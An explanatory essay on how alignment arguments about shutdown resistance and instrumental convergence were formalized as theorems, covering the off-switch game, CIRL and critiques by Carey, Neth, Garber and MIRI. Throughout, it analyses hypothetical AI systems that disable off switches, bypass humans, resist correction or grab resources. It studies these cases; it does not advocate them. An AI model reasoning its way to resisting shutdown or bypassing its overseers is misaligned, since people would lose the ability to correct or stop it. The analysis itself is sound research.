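# Formalization as a route for AI alignment arguments into machine learning conferences

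## The arguments, and what a machine learning conference asks of a paper

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue what the people who build and use them want. Many of its founding arguments were made in essays, talks and philosophy papers, in prose, about machines that nobody had yet built. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers presented several of these arguments as theorems at major AI conferences. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley presented cooperative inverse reinforcement learning at NIPS 2016 (now NeurIPS) and the off-switch game at IJCAI 2017. Alexander Turner and colleagues presented theorems about power-seeking at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Each of these papers formalized an informal argument by restating it as a mathematical model with stated assumptions and a proved result.

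Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and a main-track paper counts for much more than a workshop paper, which may present half-finished ideas. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) lists six papers relevant to long-term safety. Only two came from the main conference, including the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

### Three arguments in prose

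The oldest argument is that an AI would resist being turned off. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claimed that, unless its designers took great care, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines, and grab resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things; the behaviour would come from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems".

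The robot picks its actions by how far they advance its goal, and that goal lies partly in the future, because there are always more games to play. It can't play them without power, so if it can foresee a shutdown and prevent it with little effort, preventing it serves the goal better than allowing it. A prose version of this argument can leave unstated the premises that the robot chooses by expected results, that it foresees the shutdown, and that resisting takes little effort. Omohundro also meant the claim as a default, since he defined a "drive" as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

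Eight years later Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the argument to friends, while "very smart people" still fought it and some members of his lecture audiences stood up and screamed. This is only his side of the dispute. Still, a one-sentence argument is hard to criticize in detail because it does not show which premise the conclusion mainly depends on.

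Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, accepted Omohundro's point and looked for a design that would avoid the problem. *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes a robot with the fixed objective of fetching coffee. Death is not bad in itself for this robot, but it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, so it has reason to protect itself. Russell proposes not giving the machine a fixed objective. Its only purpose is to realize human values, but it starts out unsure what they are and learns about them by watching people's choices.

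Suppose a machine of this kind is about to do something and a person reaches for its off switch. On Russell's account, the person does that only to stop the machine from acting against human values. The machine is there to serve those values and knows that it does not fully know them, so the person's action is evidence that stopping is better. Its uncertainty alone therefore gives it a reason to keep the switch working. The argument depends heavily on the person understanding what the machine is about to do, knowing what they want and acting accordingly. Russell concedes that people are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, and computationally limited". His essay also cites his group's formal papers, so the prose and mathematical versions of this argument developed together, and it is hard to say which came first.

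Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, generalized Omohundro's observation into a thesis he named instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He holds that several instrumental values (things worth having as means to something else) would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal. Because this is true in a wide range of situations and for "a wide range of final goals", many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His leading example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for it by continuing to exist, so it will care about survival as a means even if it places no value on survival itself. People who repeat the thesis often omit his qualification that software able to copy itself may care little about any particular copy and a good deal more about its goals staying the same.

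Bostrom's definition is careful, but it leaves "several", "wide range", "likely" and "many" unquantified, so anyone who wants to prove the thesis has to decide what they mean. The definition also joins two claims that the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: that certain means would help an agent reach its goals, and that agents will in fact pursue those means. Thorstad notes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A theorem about what is useful for a goal may therefore not be enough to predict what an agent will do.

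These prose arguments had all been published, Omohundro's in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference and Bostrom's in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. But they were not in a form that a machine learning conference would accept in its main track.

### The vocabulary of the models

Most of the formal work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

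A household robot at its dock can press its own off button, which ends the episode, or roll into the hall. From the hall it can turn left into the kitchen or right into the garden, and either turn ends the episode. The five states of this MDP are dock, hall, off, kitchen and garden. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or step, say 1 for the kitchen and 0 for everything else. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gets the highest possible total reward for a given reward function. Here the optimal policy is to roll into the hall and turn left, for a total of 1. If only the garden has reward 1, the optimal policy is to roll into the hall and turn right. If only the off state does, it is to press the button.

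In two of those three cases, the optimal policy starts by rolling into the hall, although the hall never carries any reward. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, and the power-seeking theorems generalize this kind of count.

In longer problems the agent maximizes the expected value of a sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A simple reward function can lead to complicated behaviour. Russell's example is backgammon, where the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192.

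A *learned policy* is the rule that a training process actually produces, and it need not be optimal. If the kitchen has a reward of 1 and the garden a reward of 2, the optimal policy turns right. But a training process that tries routes at random and reinforces whichever gave a reward may find the kitchen early, keep going there and never try the garden. Thorstad recounts a less contrived case from Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to collect keys, and where there were many keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. A theorem about optimal policies does not directly describe either agent.

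Uncertainty about the reward function takes one more step, because in an ordinary MDP it doesn't change the agent's optimal behavior. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its owner wants it in the kitchen and a 40 percent chance that it should be in the garden, with the right place worth 1. If it can't learn anything more, the expected reward is 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.4 for the garden, and the robot behaves exactly as if those were its fixed rewards. Russell suggests that this equivalence may be one reason AI researchers neglected uncertain objectives for so long. He also points out that it fails when human actions reveal what the human wants.

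If the owner stands in the hall and always points to the right room, a robot that waits and follows the pointing earns 1 instead of 0.6. If the owner points to the wrong room a fraction e of the time, following earns 1 − e on average, which beats the robot's own guess only when e is below 0.4. If the owner errs half the time, the robot does best to ignore the pointing, so seeing it adds nothing to the robot's reward.

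The prose argument had no place for that threshold. Russell's wording later shifted in the same direction. In the essay, he says the uncertain robot has "a positive incentive" to preserve its off-switch, but in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says it has "a non-negative incentive" to let people switch it off. Non-negative includes zero, and a robot whose incentive is zero has no reason to defer. One changed word is only slight evidence, but it is the kind of change to look for.

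### How a conference judges a paper

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences, review papers in similar ways. Authors and referees are both anonymous. The referees are researchers who each review several submissions. ICML (2026) gave them four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March, and ICLR (2025), in its guide for the 2026 conference, gave them about three. The authors then reply to the reviews, and the referees discuss the paper. An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, considers all of this and makes a recommendation or a decision with more senior colleagues.

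ICML referees score each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality (what researchers usually call novelty), then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. Under soundness, ICML asks whether any proofs are "correct and based on reasonable assumptions". It also tells referees to judge soundness separately from impact, so a modest paper can be perfectly sound, and a paper with a potentially huge idea "must still meet the same bar". The appeal of an alignment argument in prose lies mostly in its impact, which under this rule cannot make up for weak support.

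NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to declare a contribution type, and the "Theory" type is the most relevant to alignment arguments. Its instructions say, "The primary criterion is the correctness of the claims." Referees should not mark a theory paper down for lacking experiments. They may count a new mathematical framework or definition as a significant contribution in itself, because a good abstraction gives researchers a vocabulary for new problems. These rules are generous to an argument about superintelligent machines, for which there was nothing to experiment on in 2016.

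Conferences also accept arguments made in prose, though through narrower routes. NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" paper type for ideas too large for one paper to validate, and it sets a high bar for their novelty and significance. Referees at ICML review position papers on a separate form, judging how well each paper supports its position without commenting on whether they agree with it.

These rules date from 2025 and 2026, and the explicit "Theory" instructions are new this year. Referees judged the papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch about a decade earlier, so the current wording is a guide to the field's norms but cannot show what instructions those referees received.

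### A valid proof and a fitting model

A referee can check whether each line of a proof follows from the ones before it, which an essay does not allow. A referee who doubts the conclusion then has to find a bad step or reject an assumption. Two referees who disagree about whether chess robots are dangerous can still agree about whether a lemma holds. Proofs also help the author, because critics have to object to something specific that the author can answer.

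Referees check proofs less thoroughly than they could. NeurIPS (2026), in its handbook for the main track, allows nine pages of main text and lets authors put proofs in an appendix, which referees "are not required to read". In its instructions for theory papers, NeurIPS asks referees to scrutinize the core arguments enough to reach a high level of confidence, but does not expect them to verify every line. On the review form, referees rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only those who choose 5 declare that they checked the mathematics carefully, and those who choose 3 or below declare that they did not.

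Even a perfectly checked proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the five-state MDP, two of the three reward functions favour rolling into the hall. Algebra can't establish whether a real household robot has anything like a reward function, whether its designers are equally likely to choose any of the three, or whether its training yields a policy close to optimal, because these depend on facts about robots and designers. Russell acknowledges this limit. He offers designs that are provably beneficial in simple cases, under assumptions he calls "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

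NeurIPS tells referees to weigh an assumption against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". Finite MDPs and optimal policies are standard in reinforcement learning, so a referee can accept them without asking whether they suit an argument about the machines that worried Omohundro. A model can therefore pass review because it is standard, even if referees have largely not examined how well it fits the original worry.

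Two testable hypotheses about the alignment papers follow from this. The first is that formalization made the arguments reviewable, so that machine learning referees could locate the assumptions, check the steps and object for a stated reason. If so, the reviews should contain objections to particular assumptions and proofs, and the authors should have had to answer them. The available evidence is skewed toward successful papers, since NeurIPS now publishes the reviews of accepted papers but those of rejected papers only when the authors agree. The second hypothesis is that formalization shifted the content of the arguments toward what could be proven. If so, the theorems should differ from the prose in a consistent direction, with optimal policies replacing trained machines and a countable "most" replacing Bostrom's "wide range". A single paper could support both hypotheses.

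## The off-switch game

Russell claimed that a machine unsure about human values would have a reason to keep its off switch working. He and three co-authors restated this claim in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) as a game in which a robot moves once and a human moves at most once. Some people held that no AI would resist shutdown unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself, but Omohundro disagreed. The four co-authors wanted a decision problem that they could solve, with parameters they could vary to see when a robot resists.

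### Act, switch off or wait

The robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel room for its owner. The action has some value U to her, positive or negative, and she knows what it is. The robot doesn't know U, but it has a belief about it, which in this model means a probability for every value U might have. Its only aim is to get the human as much value as it can expect to. (The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows at the start.)

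The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch, and the human then gets U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead, which is worth U, or press the switch, which is worth 0.

Let p(U) be the chance that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U. Waiting is then worth E[p(U) U], where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. If the robot does not wait, the best it can do is max(E[U], 0), because it acts when the expected value is positive and otherwise switches off. The *deference incentive*, or delta, is the difference between the two:

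delta = E[p(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot waits if delta is positive. If delta is negative, it acts or switches itself off without consulting anyone.

The model depends on p changing with U. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, hits the switch with a fixed probability unrelated to U. Waiting is then worth a fixed fraction of E[U], which can never beat the larger of E[U] and 0. A robot that thinks its owner's decision is also unrelated to U therefore has no reason to leave the switch alone. Nate Soares and colleagues found a similar limit in *Corrigibility* (2015), where they adjusted a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, waiting can be strictly better because the human's decision is evidence about U.

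### The proof for a perfectly rational human

A perfectly rational human lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative, so p(U) U equals max(U, 0). This is always at least U and at least 0. Averaging over the robot's belief preserves both inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least the larger of E[U] and 0. Delta therefore cannot be negative, whatever the robot believes about U.

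If E[U] is positive, the robot's alternative to waiting is to act, and delta is the average harm the human would prevent by pressing the switch. If E[U] is negative, the alternative is to switch itself off, and delta is the average benefit she would gain by letting the robot proceed. In every case delta equals the smaller of these two averages, so it is positive exactly when the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. If the robot is sure which it is, delta is zero and the robot has no preference between waiting and its alternative.

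The proof also gives the size of the incentive, which Russell's prose argument did not. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells Russell's example of a robot, Rob, that might book an expensive hotel for a woman, Alice. Rob thinks the value to Alice is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the average value when she does is 30. Asking is therefore worth 18, and delta is 8. If the range were instead −10 to 90, Rob would be 90 percent sure that Alice will like the hotel, booking would be worth 40, and asking would be worth 40.5. Delta would still be positive, as the theorem requires, but at 0.5 it would be small enough for a slight disturbance to eliminate it.

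### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose U is +10 with probability q, where q is above one half, and −10 otherwise. The human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether U is positive or negative. Acting at once has expected value 10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1). This is positive, so acting at once is the robot's best alternative to waiting.

If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and the human correctly allows it, which has probability q(1 − e). It loses 10 when the action is bad and she wrongly allows it, with probability (1 − q)e. The difference simplifies to 10(q − e). Subtracting the value of acting at once gives

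delta = 10(q − e) − 10(2q − 1) = 10(1 − q − e)

The robot would be wrong with probability 1 − q, so it waits only if the human's error rate is lower than that. The same threshold applied to the robot choosing between the kitchen and the garden.

For a human who errs 5 percent of the time, the numbers develop as follows while the robot grows more confident.

| Robot's confidence q | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Delta | Highest error rate at which waiting is no worse |
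|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 | 1% |

The human is equally reliable in every row. When the robot is 99 percent confident, it bypasses her because her mistakes would now lose more value than her corrections would save.

### The Gaussian results

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this analysis for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When the human is perfectly rational, delta rises with σ and falls as μ moves away from zero in either direction. It is about 0.4σ when μ is zero, about 0.08σ when μ is one standard deviation from zero, and less than 0.01σ when μ is two standard deviations away.

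They then let the human be "noisily rational". She allows the action with probability

p(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. As β approaches zero she becomes perfectly rational, and when it is very large she is close to tossing a coin. She errs mainly when little is at stake. With β at 10, she allows an action worth 1 only 52 percent of the time but an action worth 50 more than 99 percent of the time.

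For this setting they proved that

delta = σ² E[p′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

p′(U) is the slope of p, or how fast the chance of permission rises with the value of the action. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The proof uses a standard identity for Gaussian variables, E[U p(U)] = μ E[p(U)] + σ² E[p′(U)]. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from E[U p(U)] leaves σ² E[p′(U)] minus μ times the chance that the human presses the switch. The negative case works the same way.

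The term with |μ| is the robot's loss if shutdowns were random. The term with σ² is its gain from their not being random. So the robot waits when it is unsure enough, and the human responsive enough to the truth, for the gain to exceed the loss. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

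A designer might try to solve this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect for a robot that serves a population of customers and gets a noisy signal of what each one wants. The average value to the customers was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty increased delta but reduced that value, more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

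### Five numbers instead of a bell curve

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that neither the bell curve nor this error pattern is usually a natural assumption. They replaced the erring human with a player who always maximizes a utility function whose sign is flipped with some probability. This let them use standard game theory, and they reduced the robot's decision to five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

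The robot prefers acting to waiting if the value it would lose to mistaken shutdowns exceeds the harm it would avoid through correct ones. In the example above, it would lose 10qe and avoid 10(1 − q)(1 − e), so the net gain from waiting is again 10(1 − q − e).

The robot's choice also depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. If the robot is 99 percent confident and the human errs 5 percent of the time, but the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10, mistaken shutdowns still lose about 0.5 on average, while correct ones now save 9.5, so the robot waits. It waits whenever the possible loss exceeds about 52. A confident robot will therefore still defer on dangerous decisions if its beliefs include the possible harm and don't understate its size.

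Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that it covers arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error. Because the argument is a written proof, a reader can trace the error to a single line, which multiplies the chance of a correct decision by the average value of a good action. That step is valid only if the human's mistakes do not depend on how good the action is. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19 equally often, and the human blocks only those worth 1. She is wrong about half of the good actions, and good actions are worth 10 on average, so the formula values waiting at 5 per good action. The true figure is 9.5, because she blocks only the low-value actions. The noisily rational human is also more likely to block a good action when it is worth less, so the five numbers understate the value of waiting for her.

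### Fully updated deference

In the worked example, the robot's incentive to defer, delta, is 10(1 − q) if the human makes no mistakes, and it shrinks toward zero as the robot learns. If the human does make mistakes, delta eventually becomes negative. The robot defers because it doesn't know what the human wants, and a capable robot will learn this.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises an objection based on this fact. If a robot is uncertain about its goal and believes that human behaviour reveals it, the robot does better to study people until it has learned the goal than to let them shut it down. It can then pursue the goal itself, with no further reason to defer. A robot that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

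The off-switch game does not let the robot disable its switch, study the human until it knows U, and then decide, but this option is easy to add. If studying her carries no penalty and always succeeds, the option is worth 10q, because the robot takes good actions and drops bad ones. Waiting for her decision is worth 10(q − e), so studying her is worth 10e more. Even if she never errs, the two options tie, and the robot no longer has a strictly positive incentive to leave the switch on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed as an important limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and wrote that with other sources it might disable the switch, learn, and then choose.

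If the robot learns U, it is hard to call the outcome bad, since the robot then does what the human wants. The objection concerns a robot that learns something else. In the game, U is the human's value by definition, but somebody building a real machine has to write a rule for inferring values from behaviour. If that rule is slightly wrong, even unlimited evidence, including people's protests, will lead the machine to the wrong goal.

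Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that thinks people might want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips and considers the other two goals equally likely. Guessing between them would achieve, on average, half of what is possible, so the AI does better to let people shut it down if they would achieve more than half by pursuing their own ends. With millions of possible goals instead of two, people would need to achieve only a tiny fraction, and deference looks almost certain. But the AI can also refuse to shut down, find out which color people like, and fill the universe with paperclips in that color.

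MIRI's article also considers a repair in which designers make the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the goal. But the AI would then have no reason to defer to people, because it would have no reason to think their decisions serve that goal. If no observation can settle its uncertainty, it acts as if it had one fixed goal, like an agent in an ordinary MDP. The article describes the problem as open.

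Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in a short exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell thought the objection understated the progress made by having a machine search for human values. He said that someone who cannot guess the square root of a trillion-digit number has still achieved something by writing down a correct square-root algorithm. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but argued that if the rule is wrong, the machine will still resist shutdown, even though it learned its goal from people. Russell maintained that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. His argument started from a weak prior (a starting belief that rules out very little) that converges gradually.

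The main question is whether designers can write a starting belief that includes what people actually want. If they can, the robot's confidence will eventually be justified. Otherwise, the theorem still describes how the robot calculates, but with the wrong U. The proof does not address this question because it takes the robot's belief as given.

### A bug in the robot's own values

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a version of the problem in which a programming error can make the robot's goal differ from the human's. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if a hidden number θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it value the risky action at 54 instead of −50 when θ is 1.

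The faulty robot always prefers the risky action, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The human's instructions can only give it information about θ, and it would choose the risky action for either value. In 5 percent of cases, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which lowers her average gain by 2.5. She can gain at most 2, so on average she loses by using the robot, whatever instructions she gives. Adding a shutdown option changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey the command.

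If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can again do well by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the place where the button works, the faulty version takes it. Carey tried two repairs. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut itself down. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing makes its behaviour depend on small details, such as whether avoiding the button slightly lowers its total reward.

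None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the robot has the right belief about the human's reward function. Carey picked his numbers by hand, so they show that a small error can remove the whole incentive, but not how often that would happen. More strongly, he argues that people want an off switch for when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being free of critical errors. He would prefer a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify.

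Carey returned to the question with Tom Everitt in *Human Control* (2023), which gives four conditions that together ensure that a CIRL system will switch off whenever a vigilant human would request it. The system must be able to work out the model's hidden variable with certainty, control its own shutdown, and know everything the human has observed, and the human must never request shutdown when it isn't needed. Although these conditions aren't necessary, they are far more demanding than the two assumptions in Russell's essay, that the machine is uncertain and the person is sensible.

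### Does the robot want to hear the answer?

Neth published his objections in a philosophy journal, *Philosophical Studies*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their proof to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. Good showed that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, as long as the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real AI systems would meet these conditions. Designers may want a cautious system that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a system can rationally refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a capable system should assign some probability to failing at it.

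How much Neth's objection matters depends on what waiting means. In the original game, the human's decision takes effect automatically. If she is perfectly rational, a robot that waits gets max(U, 0), which is at least as good as either alternative for every value of U, so even a very cautious robot would wait. The objection applies if the robot instead hears her answer and then makes its own choice. Neth notes in a footnote that the game allows either reading.

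His argument about misleading signals does not depend on how cautious the robot is. In the earlier example, Rob thinks the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. A noisy microphone could cause that many errors, and so could people who mislead others or themselves about what they want. For any error rate above zero, Rob will stop asking if he is confident enough.

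Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved that the robot may not defer to an erratic human, so the existence of a threshold is not new. The 1.2 percent figure also assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong about an excellent hotel as about one she barely likes. If her errors were mostly about hotels with values near zero, Rob would tolerate more of them.

Neth's more original point is that uncertainty may not make the designers' task easier. It was supposed to make the robot defer even if they hadn't written down human preferences correctly. But once signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its starting belief, and Neth thinks writing down the right one is presumably just as hard. He also distinguishes deferring from listening. With an error rate of 2 percent, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but will book the hotel whatever she says.

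Neth argues that even if such failures were rare, a single one could be irreversible, and that nobody has given good grounds for thinking they would be rare. He describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI systems are beneficial. Strong assumptions support interesting theorems but may not hold for real systems, while weak assumptions cover more systems but prove little. He allows that somebody may find assumptions in between.

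### When the human and the robot know different things

In the original game the human knows U, so the robot has no knowledge that she lacks, which is an odd assumption for a problem about very capable machines. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped it. This criticism came from the group that built the original model, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Russell is a co-author.

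In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant's code works with only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant can tell which. The value of running the code is as follows.

| Operating system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
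|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an expected value of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected value rises to 7/4. The best joint policy has the assistant bypass the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing. This policy does better because running legacy code without asking loses at most 1, and the human can now infer from a question that the code is modern.

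Garber and colleagues also proved two general results for extreme cases. If the human knows everything that the assistant knows, there is an optimal policy in which the assistant always defers. If the assistant knows everything that the human knows, there is an optimal policy in which it never asks. Between these extremes, the assistant may defer less when the human knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the human sees only the first digit. If she sees the full version number, the best policy has the assistant run one kind of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. Better communication can also reduce deference. In another game, the assistant goes from always asking to almost never asking when one message is added to its vocabulary.

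In each example, the policy that defers less is better for the human, so a sceptic could say there is no problem. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in a model may not capture everything people care about, and that understanding shutdown incentives is useful whether or not shutdown would be good. They say they do not know whether their counterexamples resemble common situations.

They also keep several simplifications from the original game, including free human feedback. They note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. In the worked example, for instance, if asking reduces the robot's payoff by c, delta becomes 10(1 − q − e) − c, and at q = 0.95 the robot stops deferring even to a perfect human once c is above 0.5.

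More recent work has moved away from making a robot defer by making it uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an impossibility result for agents that maximize a single stream of reward. The agent has a shutdown action that leads to zero reward forever, and another action that permanently rewires its reward to a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn in a step. No single reward function can make the agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for accepting correction in every environment of this kind. One counterexample is enough to prove this, so the result rules out a universal guarantee but not good behaviour in particular settings. The paper instead proposes giving the agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority. The safety rewards come first and act as hard constraints, and the task reward counts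 only among the options they leave open. Like Carey's verified module, this gives shutdown a special status that the original game was meant to make unnecessary.

### From the prose to the model

The biggest change from the prose arguments is the robot's goal. Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot resist shutdown because they have fixed goals that leave out most of what people care about. In the off-switch game, the robot wants to maximize the human's own U, and its only defect is that it does not know U exactly. The proof needs this change because waiting yields max(U, 0) only if the human decides by the same number that the robot wants to maximize. So the theorem supports Russell's proposed solution, while Omohundro's original worry about a capable machine with the wrong goal remains mainly in Carey's example and in the argument about fully updated deference.

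| Part of the informal shutdown argument | What the off-switch game does with it | Follow-up work |
|---|---|---|
| The machine chooses by expected results | Keeps it | Neth considers other decision rules |
| Its goal is fixed and differs from what people want | Replaces it with the human's own U, which the robot knows imperfectly | Carey adds a sign error |
| It foresees shutdown and can prevent it with little effort | Keeps it in extreme form: bypassing the human is free and always works | Carey varies the cost of avoiding the button |
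| It may resist physically, copy itself or seize resources | Leaves this out | Carey briefly discusses sub-agents that ignore the button |
| The person understands what the machine is about to do | Assumes it: she knows U | Garber and colleagues give each side private information |
| The person knows what she wants and acts on it | Turns it into a variable, p(U) | Wängberg and colleagues and Neth change the error pattern |
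| The machine learns by watching people's choices | Reduces this to one decision at the switch | MIRI's article adds learning by observation |
| The machine starts with sensible uncertainty | Assumes a correct prior, and also calculates the cost of too much uncertainty | Neth and Carey consider wrong ones |
| The machine does not manipulate the person | Assumes it: asking changes neither U nor p(U) | Neth mentions the possibility and sets it aside |

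## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the off-switch game, the robot learns from a single decision by the human. In the larger game behind it, the two act together for many steps, and anything she does can give the robot evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this larger game as a formal definition of the alignment problem, which they called value alignment. They opened with King Midas and the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. Their theorems address the narrower question of how a person and a robot can best cooperate while the robot is still learning what the person wants.

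### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal, or nearly so.

Suppose a robot watches its owner move through the five-state house, from the dock into the hall and then left into the kitchen. If she acts optimally, the kitchen must be worth at least as much to her as the garden or the off state. Many reward functions fit her behaviour, including 1 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, or 5 for the kitchen and 4 for the garden. Zero everywhere also fits, because every route is then optimal. IRL algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among the candidates. Some use a heuristic to pick a single reward function, while others assign each candidate a probability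 and allow for some noise in the person's choices.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the plan to solve value alignment by having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it. One is that a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning would start wanting coffee itself. They fixed this by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximize the human's reward, which it can do better as it learns what that reward is.

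The other flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts as if the robot were not there. Somebody who makes coffee efficiently shows the robot very little about where the spare supplies are or what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it these things, and the robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol. Hadfield-Menell used language as a more extreme example in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). Under IRL, a person cannot describe her goals to a system in words and can only show it how she would like it to talk.

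### The components of the game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game is a Markov decision process with a second player and a hidden reward parameter. The example in the right-hand column is from the paper.

| Component | Meaning | Office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
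| A_H | The human's actions | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| A_R | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock with certainty |
| Θ | The possible values of the hidden parameter θ | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
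| P₀ | The starting probabilities of states and of θ | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The weight of later rewards | 1, so the robot's round counts in full |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step they both see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn only because both get more reward if the robot knows θ; the definition doesn't mention teaching or learning. A similar 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the robot's environment, so she could not decide to teach.

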